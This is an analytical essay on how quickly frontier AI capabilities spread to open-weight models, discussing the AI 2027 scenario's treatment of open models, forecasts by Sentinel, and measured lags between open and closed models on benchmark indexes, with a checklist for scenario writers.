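State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights. Such a theft could add only one actor to those with the capability. A forecaster would still have to ask whether the thief can run the model and whether the thief would share it. In a later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent fine-tunes the stolen Agent-2 in order to release it as "Deep-1". How far the capability then spreads depends heavily on whether DeepCent offers Deep-1 as a service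 or as a download.

### Why open models barely appear in the scenario

In *AI 2027*, an open-weight model in early 2026 matches the best model that OpenBrain had released by late 2025. After that, the scenario is almost entirely about closed models. Andrew Dickson objects in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* that this ignores much of what could go wrong. His main objection stands, although he wrongly says that the scenario doesn't mention any open-weight models.

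Dickson points to a model that, in February 2028 of the story, can plan how to create a "mirror life" organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, almost anyone could have that ability by February 2029. The scenario should then include an explanation of why a capability that terrifies the characters in 2028 isn't mentioned a year later.

Kokotajlo replied that some minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he wasn't confident. He thinks governments and companies would by then have so many superintelligent systems that they would probably catch any terrorists who used the open model. He also doubts that many groups want to build a supervirus and lack only the expertise. Evidence of about ten such groups would make him much more concerned.

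So Dickson and Kokotajlo disagree less about when copying will happen than about what the world will be like by then. By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and a year-old model is far weaker than the newest ones. But a terrorist needs a fixed level of capability, and a model that has it keeps it even when others have better models. Kokotajlo's answer works only if defenders have far stronger AI and have already put it to use. If progress is much slower than in the story, Dickson's objection becomes stronger.

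The scenario contains a possible reason for open models to fade. In mid-2026, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one collective led by DeepCent, so a single organization would make release decisions that several companies had made separately. Dean expects Chinese developers to share their methods fairly freely until the theft in early 2027 and then become secretive. Neither text discusses how these changes would affect what other countries could download. In the real 2026, Chinese companies kept competing and made different choices about releasing weights. Alibaba withheld those of Qwen 3.6 Plus, while Moonshot published those of K3 and K3.1 Pro.

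Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different reason in *Situational Awareness*, which Dickson quotes. He expected open models to fall further behind within a couple of years because leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. His forecast concerns reproduction, and it has not come true on general indexes, where the average lag that Epoch AI reports has barely changed.

### Two forecasts that sound alike

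In April 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when an open-source AI would have capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. The average answer was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese "Fable-level" model would exist by March 2027. A reader asked how the two predictions differed.

The April question is about open models from any country, so a yes means others can copy the capability. A closed Chinese model would count for the later question even if nobody outside its developer could download it. The later question also has a clear threshold, a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just above the 159 that Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The April question's threshold, "Mythos-level", is vaguer. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than Mythos Preview, on one general index, but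 Mythos drew attention for hacking, where K3 did much worse than the best closed models.

### The lag that was supposed to reach zero

The lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in a straight line, which reached zero around December 3. Raschka put the lag on that date at 93 days. That figure comes from a different index, so it isn't an exact test of Dborin's projection, but the gap was clearly not zero.

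It would be unfair to treat this as a serious forecast that failed, because Dborin joked about fleeing to a remote island and then argued against his own headline. The average lag over a wider set of benchmarks was flat. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while it had grown moderately on most other tests. He concluded that the prediction depends largely on the choice of measure.

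Open models did gain on closed ones on the main index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open model was about 13 points behind the best closed one in spring 2025 and 6 points behind in April 2026. Mozilla put the gap at three points on September 1. But a small gap in points can still mean a lag of months. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released it in July.

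*How far behind is open-source AI?* also used the main index and put the lag at 3.4 months in June. That was longer than the smallest lag in its record, the 2.2 months set by DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, although the fitted line was still falling.

The lag also drops with each strong open release and grows again until the next one, which a straight line doesn't show. A follower needs time to match a new closed model, even if it publishes the weights immediately. Moonshot saved time by building K3.1 Pro from K3, but the weights still came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. For the lag to reach zero, an open developer would have to match each closed model on the day of its release or earlier. That is possible, but the developer would have to become a leader, and past speeds of catching up are little help in predicting when that might happen.

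### Questions to answer before giving a speed

A scenario writer who wants to say that a capability "spreads within a year" should first answer four questions.

1. Which capability is it? By Epoch AI's estimates, open models are further behind on hacking than on general ability. The writer also needs to choose between a fixed level and the current frontier, because a follower can reach the first and still be far from the second.
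2. Which actor is it? A cloud company can run K3 on the day of its release, a university may have to wait for chips, and a person with a laptop needs a much smaller model.
3. Does the actor need access, or the ability to build? In the first example, the university gets access after 10.5 months on average but can't train such a model until month 40. If the same odds applied independently to five generations of models, there would be a 53% chance that the followers published no match for at least one of them.
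4. Who would release the weights? The writer should name the developers that could match the model, estimate when they would do so and how likely each is to publish, and then look for anything that could stop several of them at once.

Whether today's best AI hacking abilities will be widespread by the end of 2027 depends on which actors the forecast covers. For a criminal group with money to rent chips, it depends mostly on whether companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai catch up on hacking and keep publishing their models. For a small government that wants to train its own successors to these models, next year's releases would be a useful starting point, but it would still need the compute, data and staff for a full training run.
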